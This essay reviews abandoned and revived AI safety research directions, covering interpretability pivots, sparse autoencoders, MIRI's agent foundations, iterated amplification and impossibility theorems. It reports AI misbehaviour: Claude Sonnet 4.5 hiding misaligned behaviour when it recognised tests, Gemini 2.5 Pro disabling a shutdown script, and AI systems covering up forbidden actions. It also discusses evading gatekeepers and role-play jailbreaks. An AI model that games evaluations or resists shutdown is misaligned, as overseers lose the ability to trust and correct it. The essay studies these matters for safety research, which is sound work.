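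Some safety work does not need a complete account of how a model works. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons by what activates them and what they add, without further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

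Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a model before and after additional training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden. In another test, they examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, and studying the neurons helped show how.

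## Directions set aside that have not come back

Researchers have also set aside directions that nobody has revived so far. Comparing these with the revived directions is useful but rough, because nobody has a full list of abandoned directions to sample from. Stopping may have been right in some cases, and in others it is too early to say.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

The most ambitious goal of mechanistic interpretability was to explain everything a network computes. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers hoped to say for sure that a model contained no deception. They were far from this even with tiny networks. In January 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that it did not know of any explanation of how a simple network with one hidden layer recognises handwritten digits. The team had expected digits to be easier than language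 but found them harder than expected, and switched to language models.

The main hope was the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activity as features from a learned dictionary. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on the method, and at first measured mainly how accurately it rebuilt the original activity. A lower error was better, but nobody knew how low it had to be. Nanda says he learned little in the first half of that year.

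The reconstruction error was large. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit through several layers takes several autoencoders, which could make the predictions even worse.

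In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, compared two probes on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The first was a linear probe, a single artificial neuron much like one of Rosenblatt's output units. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers that a model produces while reading a prompt, and classifies the prompt as harmful if the sum is above zero. Training on labelled prompts sets the weights. The second probe used a few of the autoencoder's features as its inputs instead.

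The researchers expected the autoencoder probe, which was built from a few meaningful features, to work better on unfamiliar prompts. If many of the harmful prompts in the training data used role-play to get around a model's safeguards, a linear probe might learn to detect role-play instead of harm. The autoencoder probe seemed less likely to make that mistake. The researchers tested both probes on tricks that were not in the training data. The autoencoder probe did worse, while the linear probe worked very well and took little compute. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders "for the moment".

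In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same. Autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* still calls it reasonable to continue with more ambitious versions, as long as nobody takes that to mean the current ones are great.

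In the test on harmful intent, the researchers already knew what they were looking for. Nanda thinks sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but do worse than simple methods at detecting or changing a known concept. The results are therefore good evidence against using sparse autoencoders as detectors, but weaker evidence against complete reverse engineering, which might succeed with different components.

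### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, announced that the team had given up near-complete reverse engineering of models as its goal and turned to problems where progress could help make powerful AI safe within about ten years. For each project, the team now looks for a proxy task, a measurable test on current models that stands in for the real aim. For example, one group of researchers trains a hidden goal into a model, and another group tries to find it.

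The team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour at all in Anthropic's standard tests, largely because it was good at recognising tests. The company's researchers recorded its activity on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model worked:

new activity = activity − α × (activity on test prompt − activity on real-user prompt)

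where α sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly solved the problem, so the true rate may have been higher. The researchers understood very little about how the model worked, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this one pair of prompts.

Google DeepMind also listed technical obstacles, including superposition and the autoencoders' persistent error. Another was that when researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which hides what the disabled part was doing. Models also increasingly work as agents over many steps, with some randomness in each, so a full explanation of what they do would be far more complicated.

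The team described complete reverse engineering as one bet among several. It did not call the goal impossible or say that others should stop. It kept its methods for reading and changing internal activity, and still finds sparse autoencoders useful for exploration. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda had described a more modest target of picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. That would catch about 81% of what the model was using at any moment, which would be valuable for monitoring but could not rule out deception.

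Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be used, giving the example of Newton before he had a theory of mechanics. He thought much of the field had given up on understanding intelligence. One reply was that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Dan Hendrycks, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, called the outcome entirely foreseeable. He was right about the most ambitious goal, but interpretability researchers also did the work on Sonnet 4.5.

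Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components. This proved difficult, and the team now favours work likely to improve safety within 18 months. Lindsey also argues that interpretability has become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less. AI systems have also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

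The first of these reasons weakens part of Google DeepMind's case for simple methods. Its researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused because it could not both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. This approach works only if a model writes down the reasoning behind its behaviour.

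Anthropic kept the tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that uses two copies of a language model. The first turns a record of the model's activity into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activity closely match the original. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and other methods supported the finding.

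The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a fluent description could still be wrong. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

The neuron studies of late 2026 suggest the opposite. Cammarata calls his retrained InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. If he is right about superposition, researchers would not need an autoencoder, and two of Google DeepMind's obstacles would largely disappear. Self-repair and the length of an agent's work would remain obstacles.

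Two leading teams have changed their priorities, but many people still work on reverse engineering. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of the field, estimates that they are equivalent to 100 to 200 full-time researchers. That is more than most areas of AI safety have ever had.

### MIRI's technical programme

In its early research, MIRI looked for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, hoping people could use it to build AI they understood. One problem was how a program should reason about other programs, including copies of itself. One example of this work is a paper by Andrew Critch, which MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a year late.

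Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This looks circular, because each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, solves the problem. It states that if a formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate:

1. If X is provable, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates.
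2. Each program then cooperates, so X is true.
3. The system can prove steps 1 and 2 for itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X.
4. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The original theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof. Critch showed that the argument also works for programs that stop searching after a fixed limit, as long as that limit is high enough.

In 2017 MIRI shifted much of its effort to a new project and published little about it. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, described the aim as practical foundations for alignable AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights that trains neural networks. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether the cause was their execution,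 the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

By 2024 their doubts extended well beyond their own project. According to a footnote in MIRI's strategy update that year, both men think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should work on enhancing human intelligence instead. Their project's failure is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially since the project deliberately avoided the kind of AI that everyone else was building.

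The 2020 verdict did not cover MIRI's older theoretical work. That year MIRI named two pieces of this work as its most interesting public research. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames describe mathematically how to divide the world into an agent and its environment. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, concerns agents in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. Kosoy has continued to develop it outside MIRI, which stopped supporting its own agent foundations team in 2024.

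Whether MIRI's agent foundations research succeeded depends on the standard. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee called the agent foundations team a clear success because many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. The same employee thought a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee is not a neutral judge, and the theory has not yet led to a method that developers use to make AI systems safer.

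### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano developed iterated amplification from about 2015 as a way to train AI on tasks that are too big for a person to do or judge. Like debate, it tries to reduce a large question to small ones. It works in four steps:

1. Train a model to imitate a person who answers small questions.
2. Give the person a larger question and several copies of the model. The person splits up the question, hands the parts to the copies and combines their answers.
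3. Train a new model to produce the combined answer directly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with copies of the new model.

Suppose a person can check one page for spelling mistakes, and so can the first model. With ten copies of the model, the person can check ten pages. A model trained to imitate that team can check ten pages alone, so the next team can check 100 and the one after that 1,000. The third new model does the work of 1,111 people arranged in a tree, with one at the top, ten below, then 100, then 1,000. But no person has to handle more than ten answers at once.

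Christiano hoped that such a model would inherit the intentions of the people it imitated, because it would learn to do what a careful person with a lot of help would do, rather than whatever gets a high score. In 2018 he, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a simple program standing in for the person. The models learned to solve the problems even though they were not given the right answers to the full-sized versions, and training took only modestly longer than it would have with those answers.

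Many tasks are harder to split than a spelling check. Someone who reads only page 3 of a contract can't notice that it contradicts page 870. A person could ask for a summary of each page and compare the summaries, but whoever summarises page 3 may leave out the clause that matters. Errors also add up. If each of the 1,111 people is right 99.9% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, the final answer is right only about a third of the time.

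Obfuscated arguments are a problem for amplification as well as debate. Ordinary language models also learned to do many large tasks whole, which made the extra work of splitting tasks up harder to justify. Christiano moved on to other theoretical problems. Ought, a nonprofit that had studied how well people can answer questions by splitting them into parts, began building Elicit, an AI tool for searching research papers.

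Several parts of the method survive. In 2021 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books by summarising short sections, then summarising the summaries. People could judge each step without reading the book. People who had read the book rated about 5% of the results as good as an average human summary, but many were closer to a list of events than a coherent account. Developers now routinely use a process much like steps 2 and 3, in which they let a model spend a long time on a problem, alone or with other copies, and train it or a smaller model to reach the same answer faster.

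The argument for safety has held up less well. It relied on a person making the decisions at every point in the tree. In current systems, another model usually splits up the task, and much of the training rewards results regardless of how the model got them. Good performance from such systems is evidence that splitting tasks and imitating the result is useful, but not that the final model shares anyone's intentions.

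### Soares's verdicts of 2022

In 2022 Soares reviewed about a dozen plans for aligning AI and concluded that most did not address the central problem. He expects what he calls a sharp left turn, when an AI's abilities suddenly start to work far outside its training but its alignment does not. He compares this to evolution, which shaped people to have children, though they still invented birth control. On this view, a plan needs to explain why an AI's goals would stay the same through such a change.

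| Plan | Idea | Soares's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful AI | Train an AI to be truthful, then ask whether it is plotting anything | Nobody knows how to keep an AI truthful through the change |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Train a second system to report what the first one knows | The first system's new concepts may become unreadable |
| AI services | Divide the work among limited systems | They will be too weak, or one of them will have the whole problem |
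| Natural abstractions | Find concepts that any intelligent system would share | Aims at the right problem, but will probably fail |
| Interpretability | Understand what happens inside the system | Well worth doing, but unlikely to be enough |
| Political agreement | Persuade companies or governments not to race | Worth attempting, but will not happen and would not be enough |

Most of the review consists of imaginary conversations, and Soares warned that he had probably misrepresented some of the people in them. He thought better of the few people working in MIRI's style, who he said were at least trying to tackle the hard problems. But he expected such work to take a century to produce enough understanding to align an AI if it continued at the past decade's rate of progress. He called the problem "normally hard" and attributed his pessimism to how few people were working on it.

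These verdicts concern systems that have been through the change, so the success of today's models does not refute them. Some people had told Soares that they would take his view more seriously if language models turned out to be unusually bad at ethical questions. He replied that he had never predicted this and did not expect much more warning than there had already been. For the same reason, the misbehaviour of current agents does not strongly support his view. Because he expects so few early signs, his forecast is hard to refute, but other people also have little reason to accept it.

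Stuart Armstrong, Mindermann's co-author on the reward-learning theorem, disagreed with Soares about the value of small experiments. He said that philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could, at least for now, and that progress now required practical tests. His group trained an image classifier on faces that each had a word on them matching the expression, so the labels could refer to either. When the classifier later saw a smiling face with the word "SAD" on it, it was supposed to detect the ambiguity and ask for clarification. Soares thought this was worth doing but had little to do with controlling a much more capable AI.

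People can test some of Soares's reasons sooner. If his objection to eliciting latent knowledge is right, tools for reading a model's concepts should start to fail as models become much more capable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their written descriptions became more informative during training for three Claude models, up to Opus 4.6. This is mildly encouraging, but those models improved gradually, and Soares was worried about a sudden jump in capability.

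### How these cases differ from the revivals

In most of the revivals, people could name the missing piece. Neural networks needed a way to train hidden units, and verification needed proofs that took less work. Someone who had never heard of the original project could supply the piece. Critics of complete reverse engineering have likewise listed its obstacles, so others can work on them. But an outsider would not know what to fix in MIRI's 2017 project, because its researchers published little of the work and did not know why it had failed.

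Nanda, Lindsey and Soares had also worked on the directions they set aside, and had good reason to want them to succeed. Their doubts therefore deserve more weight than those of Minsky and Papert, who were attacking a rival approach. But researchers can still be wrong about their own work. Widrow's group spent years trying to train a second layer before it gave up, and the method it was looking for existed within a decade.

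Researchers lowered their goals both in the directions that were revived and in those that have not come back. Reward learning succeeded after researchers settled for predicting which of two answers a rater would prefer. Interpretability teams have also settled for a more limited goal, and their monitors may turn out to be the useful form of the idea. That would count as a success for interpretability, but complete reverse engineering would remain set aside.

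Too little time has passed to rule out a revival of any of these directions. The 1986 paper on backpropagation came seventeen years after *Perceptrons*, and the first well-known verified systems came thirty years after De Millo and colleagues attacked program verification. MIRI gave up on its project six years ago, and Google DeepMind announced its change of course only last December.

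## How to judge a claim of futility and decide when to stop

An impossibility theorem is the most convincing kind of futility claim, but it shows only that a goal conflicts with a set of assumptions. People still have to decide whether to give up the goal or one of the assumptions, and they often give up the goal too quickly.

### What can give way in an impossibility theorem

Dardashti divides an impossibility theorem into parts: the goal, the assumptions about the world, the mathematics that represents them, the framework of the proof, and sometimes background knowledge that the result would contradict. These cannot all be right together, so researchers have to give up at least one. They tend to drop the goal because nobody has achieved it yet, while the other parts look like settled science. In the case of supersymmetry, the weak part was the mathematics.

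The goal also needs to be stated exactly, because a theorem that rules out one goal may leave a weaker one open. For example, a proof that no method can guarantee safety on every possible input does not rule out a method that guarantees safety on the inputs a system will actually receive.

### The assumption in von Neumann's proof

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only how likely each result of a measurement is. Hidden variables would be extra facts about a particle that settle the result in advance, and von Neumann's 1932 proof was supposed to rule them out.

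An electron's spin shows where his argument goes wrong. A measurement of spin along one direction, x, gives 1 or −1, and so does a measurement along a second direction, y, at right angles to it. Physicists can also measure the quantity x + y by setting the magnet halfway between the two directions. That gives 1.41 or −1.41 (the square root of 2, with either sign). For electrons prepared with their spin along x, the results are:

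| Quantity | Possible results | Average |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 or −1 | 1 |
| y | 1 or −1 | 0 |
| x + y | 1.41 or −1.41 | 1 |

The averages add up, since 1 + 0 = 1. Von Neumann assumed that they would also add up for particles whose hidden variables fix every result. For such a particle, the average is the result, so the result for x + y would have to be −2, 0 or 2. But measuring x + y always gives 1.41 or −1.41, so he concluded that no such particles exist.

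Bell rejected the assumption in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (1966). Measuring x + y takes a separate experiment with the magnet at a third angle, so its result need not be the sum of the results for x and y. Only the averages over many particles have to add up. Bell supported this with a simple model in which one extra number fixes the result of every spin measurement and the averages match quantum mechanics exactly.

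In *Homer nodded*, Mermin and Schack (2018) count four assumptions in von Neumann's proof. They think he blamed the two that connect physical quantities with the mathematics of the theory. Giving up either would have wrecked quantum mechanics, which explains why his conclusion was so strong. He seems never to have considered giving up the addition rule for single particles, though almost nothing would have been lost by doing so.

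Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, questions the standard history, in which the proof convinced physicists that hidden variables were impossible until Bell exposed the mistake. Reichenberger (2024), in *Grete Hermann's ethical philosophy of physics*, asks for a more accurate account than the familiar story of Hermann's forgotten refutation. Bell wrote that doubts about the proof had been spreading since 1952, when David Bohm published a theory with hidden variables. Bohm's counterexample was therefore in print for fourteen years before Bell's explanation appeared.

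Bell showed that in all but the simplest systems, hidden variables can work only if the result of a measurement may depend on what else the apparatus measures at the same time. This claim is narrower than von Neumann's and more useful, because theorists can learn from it what their theory must look like. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* argues that such guidance is an overlooked part of the value of many no-go theorems. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) applies the idea to AI by turning each impossibility result into a design rule, but acknowledges that a result would count against this approach if its only lesson were to avoid the problem.

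### Five classes of impossibility result

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the impossibility results that matter for AI into five classes. Most arise because something small has to cover something larger, as when finite data must pick out one theory from an infinite list. The last column of the table adds a common response to each class.

| Class | Obstacle | Example | Common response |
|---|---|---|---|
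| Deduction | No procedure settles every case | Rice's theorem | Accept only cases that come with a proof |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data | Behaviour does not reveal what a person wants | Add an assumption or another kind of data |
| Induction | Many theories fit the same finite data | No-free-lunch theorems | Assume that some problems are more likely than others |
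| Trade-offs | Desirable conditions conflict | Arrow's theorem | Choose which condition to relax |
| Intractability | Finding the answer takes too long | Checking an arbitrary neural network | Build systems that are easy to check |

### A gatekeeper for programs

Suppose an AI agent writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves that the gatekeeper cannot have two complete rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones, if a machine must be able to check the evidence for every verdict. He proves this for each of three rules: never perform a forbidden action, never let the output depend on a secret, and eventually answer every request.

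For the first rule, anyone who watches a program for long enough will catch every violation, but no rulebook can identify every safe program. One of his examples searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. For the other two rules, no rulebook can identify every safe program or every unsafe one.

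The theorem depends on several assumptions that real systems can break:

| Assumption | How a real system breaks it |
|---|---|
| Programs may run for ever | The cryptocurrency network Ethereum limits the computation in every transaction |
| The gatekeeper must admit every safe program | The checker for eBPF, which adds small programs to an operating system's core, rejects any it cannot prove safe |
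| The gatekeeper must decide before the program runs | A monitor blocks the forbidden action when the program attempts it |
| The rule concerns what the program does | The gatekeeper admits only programs written in one simple, recognisable form |

A time limit makes the question answerable, but not always quickly. A program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. Any prediction that arrives before the time limit is wrong about that program, so a gatekeeper that is always right must sometimes run for about as long as the program could. This part of the result still applies to real systems.

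It rarely matters for ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each one for 128 steps caught every unsafe program whose status he could establish. This offers limited reassurance about AI safety, because a scheming AI, unlike a random program, would try to get past a gatekeeper.

### How long agreement takes

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation in which people and AI systems exchange messages until they roughly agree about each task. He proves that for some sets of tasks, any method needs a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

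M × N² × log(1/ε)

where M is the number of tasks, N is the number of people and AI systems, and ε is the disagreement they can tolerate. He concludes that alignment over too many tasks is bound to be inefficient.

The bound is prohibitive only when the number of tasks is astronomical and each needs its own discussion. For one person, one AI system, a million tasks and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 27 million bits, or roughly three megabytes, ignoring constant factors. The proof also uses separate tasks, so settling one does not help with the next. Real tasks overlap, so someone who has taught an assistant to keep medical letters private does not have to start again with medical emails.

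Nayebi also gives an example with two agents that have limited computing power. His upper bound on the number of steps his method needs for them to agree is a number about 26 billion digits long. But the task in the example has only one possible state, so the agents have almost nothing to disagree about. The figure is therefore better evidence that the bound is loose than that agreement is hard.

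His practical advice holds despite these objections. He recommends choosing a limited set of things to agree on, and notes that agreement is easier when the AI starts with beliefs similar to people's, as it may after training on human text.

Yao makes the bolder claim that safe AI systems occupy zero volume among all possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. Even if the volume is zero, that conclusion does not follow, because training does not pick systems at random. The lines through a given dot also make up a zero share of all the straight lines on a page, but you can easily draw one with a ruler.

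### "Neither solvable nor sufficient"

Großmann (2026) makes three claims in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* and draws on many such theorems for one of them. The first is that alignment has no clear target, because people's values conflict and change, possibly under the influence of AI itself. The second is that even with a clear target, nobody can guarantee that a system will meet it. The third is that aligned systems could still collectively harm society.

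The second claim assumes that "solving" alignment means a general guarantee and that the system will work under open-ended conditions. A developer can make the second assumption false by restricting what the system may do. Großmann accepts that people can achieve narrow objectives in restricted settings and that many applications do not need perfect behaviour. The title is therefore much stronger than the argument.

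His point about scale still holds. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it fails a thousand times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each failure does, so developers need far stronger evidence that a system won't attack power stations than that it won't write rude replies.

The third claim concerns the value of success, V in the inequality p × V > C, and no theorem about verification is relevant to it. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which groups of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He concedes that no such study has established that the individual agents were aligned to begin with. The claim is plausible, but it supports adding research on groups of agents rather than stopping research on single agents.

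### Dividing people among rival approaches

A futility claim can also do harm by driving all researchers away from an approach at once. If every researcher chooses the approach most likely to work, they may all choose the same one, even though the field would do better with a few people working on others. The philosopher Philip Kitcher analysed this problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990).

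Suppose ten researchers can work on approach A, which has a 70% chance of being workable, or approach B, which has a 20% chance, and at most one of the two is workable. Each person on a workable approach has an independent 40% chance of success. With a people on A and b on B, the chance that somebody succeeds is

0.7 × (1 − 0.6ᵃ) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.6ᵇ)

| People on A | People on B | Chance of success |
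|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 70% |
| 9 | 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 4 | 84% |

The best division puts four of the ten researchers on an approach that all ten consider unlikely to work. Kitcher argued that ambition can push researchers towards such a division. If everyone on the winning approach shares the credit equally, each of ten people on the favoured approach, A, can expect 7% of it, while the first person to move to the unlikely approach, B, can expect 8%. A second person would get only 6.4% by moving, compared with 7.7% for staying, so nine people stay on A and one works on B. In this example, competition for credit achieves roughly half of the possible benefit, and a funder would have to pay people to get the rest.

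### When sharing results leads a group astray

Kitcher's model takes each approach's chance of success as given. In papers from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman asked how a group that learns from its own results can abandon the better option. One of his examples is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria cause many ulcers.

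The following small run uses his basic set-up. Four doctors have an old treatment that works half the time. A new one works 60% of the time, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 60% or 40%. In each round, only the doctors who think the new treatment is probably better use it, each on ten patients. A doctor's odds that the new treatment is better are multiplied by 1.5 after each success and divided by 1.5 after each failure.

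Ana and Chen try the new treatment in the first round, and by bad luck it works for only four of Ana's patients and three of Chen's. The table shows each doctor's confidence that the new treatment is better, first if everyone sees all the results, and then if the doctors stand in a ring (Ana, Ben, Chen, Dev) and each sees only their own results and their two neighbours'.

| Doctor | At the start | Everyone shares | Ring |
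|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 85% | 33% | 72% |
| Ben | 40% | 6% | 6% |
| Chen | 60% | 12% | 23% |
| Dev | 30% | 4% | 4% |

When everyone shares results, all four go back to the old treatment and collect no more data on the new one, so they never discover their mistake. In the ring, Ana has not seen Chen's results, so she carries on with the new treatment. If she then has six successes in every ten, Ben joins her after four more rounds. With these starting beliefs, the chance that everyone gives up in the first round is about 2% with full sharing and 0.2% in the ring.

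In Zollman's simulations, groups that shared less were more likely to settle on the better option but took longer. He also found that stubborn researchers could help keep a group from settling on the worse option, but a group that was both stubborn and poorly connected might never agree.

In 2017 Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the numbers in the model and found that the effect appears only when learning is hard, which means few researchers, small experiments and a small difference between the options. Otherwise, full sharing is about as reliable as limited sharing, and faster. Learning is hard in this sense in some alignment research, such as debate experiments with a few hundred human judges. But even there, hiding results would have a serious drawback, since other people could not check them. It seems better to publish everything and pay one team to continue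 after the others have left.

### When an unlikely direction is worth a small team

Suppose a funder could pay three people for two years to work on a direction with a 3% chance of success. The funder values success at $100 million, so the expected value is $3 million. AI then makes the experiments or proofs ten times cheaper.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
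| Experiments | $4.8 million | $0.48 million |
| Total | $6 million | $1.68 million |
| Chance of success needed to break even | 6% | 1.7% |

The project has gone from a poor investment to a good one, although nobody has learned anything new about whether the idea is right. This result depends on how the budget is split between salaries and experiments. If salaries had been $4.8 million and experiments $1.2 million, the total would have fallen only to $4.92 million, and the project would still not be worth its cost.

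Cheap experiments don't by themselves justify funding an unlikely direction, because they also make its rivals cheaper to test. Suppose a favoured direction has a 40% chance of being workable, an unlikely one has a 5% chance, and at most one of them is workable. Each project in a workable direction has an independent 10% chance of success. The first project in the unlikely direction adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of any success. In the favoured direction, the first project adds 4 points and the tenth still adds about 1.5, so a funder who can afford ten projects should put them all there.

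A direction that deserves no money at one price can deserve a large share when projects become cheaper. If every project costs a tenth as much, the same money buys a hundred. After 20 projects in the favoured direction, another one there adds less to the chance of success than a first project in the unlikely direction. The best division is now 60 projects in the favoured direction and 40 in the unlikely one, which raises the overall chance of success from 40% to 45%.

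These numbers hold only if the hundred projects are independent attempts. If the same AI model designs all of them, they will probably overlook the same things, and the later ones will add less to the chance of success. The gain also depends on the guess that the unlikely direction has a 5% chance of being workable. If that chance were 1%, the best division of projects would raise the overall chance of success by less than one percentage point.

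### The case for stopping

People who continue with a weak direction are not working on a better one. Even a correct method will come too late if it needs thirty years and powerful AI arrives within ten. Großmann argues that, for the field as a whole, waiting for a complete solution to alignment could delay work on making institutions more resilient, which would help whether or not a solution ever comes.

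A run of failures should count more heavily against an idea that would have succeeded quickly if it were right. Suppose a team gives its direction a 30% chance of being workable, then works on it for five years without success.

| Chance of success per year if the direction is workable | Chance that it is workable after five failed years |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7% |
| 5% | 25% |

A team that expected to succeed quickly and hasn't has good reason to stop. If it expected slow progress, it has learned little from the lack of results, but it also faces a long wait. Researchers should therefore estimate how long success will take before they start, because afterwards it is tempting to say that the problem was always going to take decades.

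Work can also persist because it is easy. Researchers will keep publishing papers in a direction that has ready-made code, public data and a metric to improve, whether or not the work helps anyone. Research on sparse autoencoders was partly like this in 2024, with its focus on reconstruction error. It is a bad sign if a team can describe how its method has improved but cannot name anything people can now do with it.

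A team can stop working on a direction because it has a better use for its time, without declaring the direction hopeless. That reason applies only to the team and leaves others free to continue. Saying that the direction cannot work is a claim about everyone's prospects and needs much stronger evidence.

### Practices for stopping and restarting

Before a team abandons a direction, it should write down what result would make it reconsider, in enough detail for an outsider to recognise that result. For sparse autoencoders, the result could be a probe built from their features that beats a linear probe at detecting harmful requests of a kind absent from the training data. For a direction that takes too much labour, it could be a level of productivity. For example, a company that rejected verification in 2010 because of the labour seL4 required could have decided to look again when somebody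 verified 10,000 lines of code per person-year.

The team should also set a date to review the decision and name a reviewer, preferably someone who had no part in the original argument. Claims about cost probably need yearly review while AI is changing prices this quickly. Claims based on an impossibility theorem can wait longer, but a working counterexample should prompt an immediate review, as Bohm's theory should have done in 1952.

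Code, data and records of failed attempts make a research direction much easier to revive. Cammarata could revise his interpretation of the neuron for cats and cars because InceptionV1 was still available, whereas MIRI's 2017 project left outsiders little to build on.

Researchers can more easily decide whether to stop or restart work on a method if they test it on tasks where they can measure success. In the AssistanceZero experiment, anyone could count the correct blocks. Safety needs harsher tests, because rare failures matter most. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests, and observes that the 0.1% of cases a system fails are more informative than a score of 99.9%. When one team looks for a goal that another has planted in a model, the second team knows the right answer and can tell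 whether the method worked.
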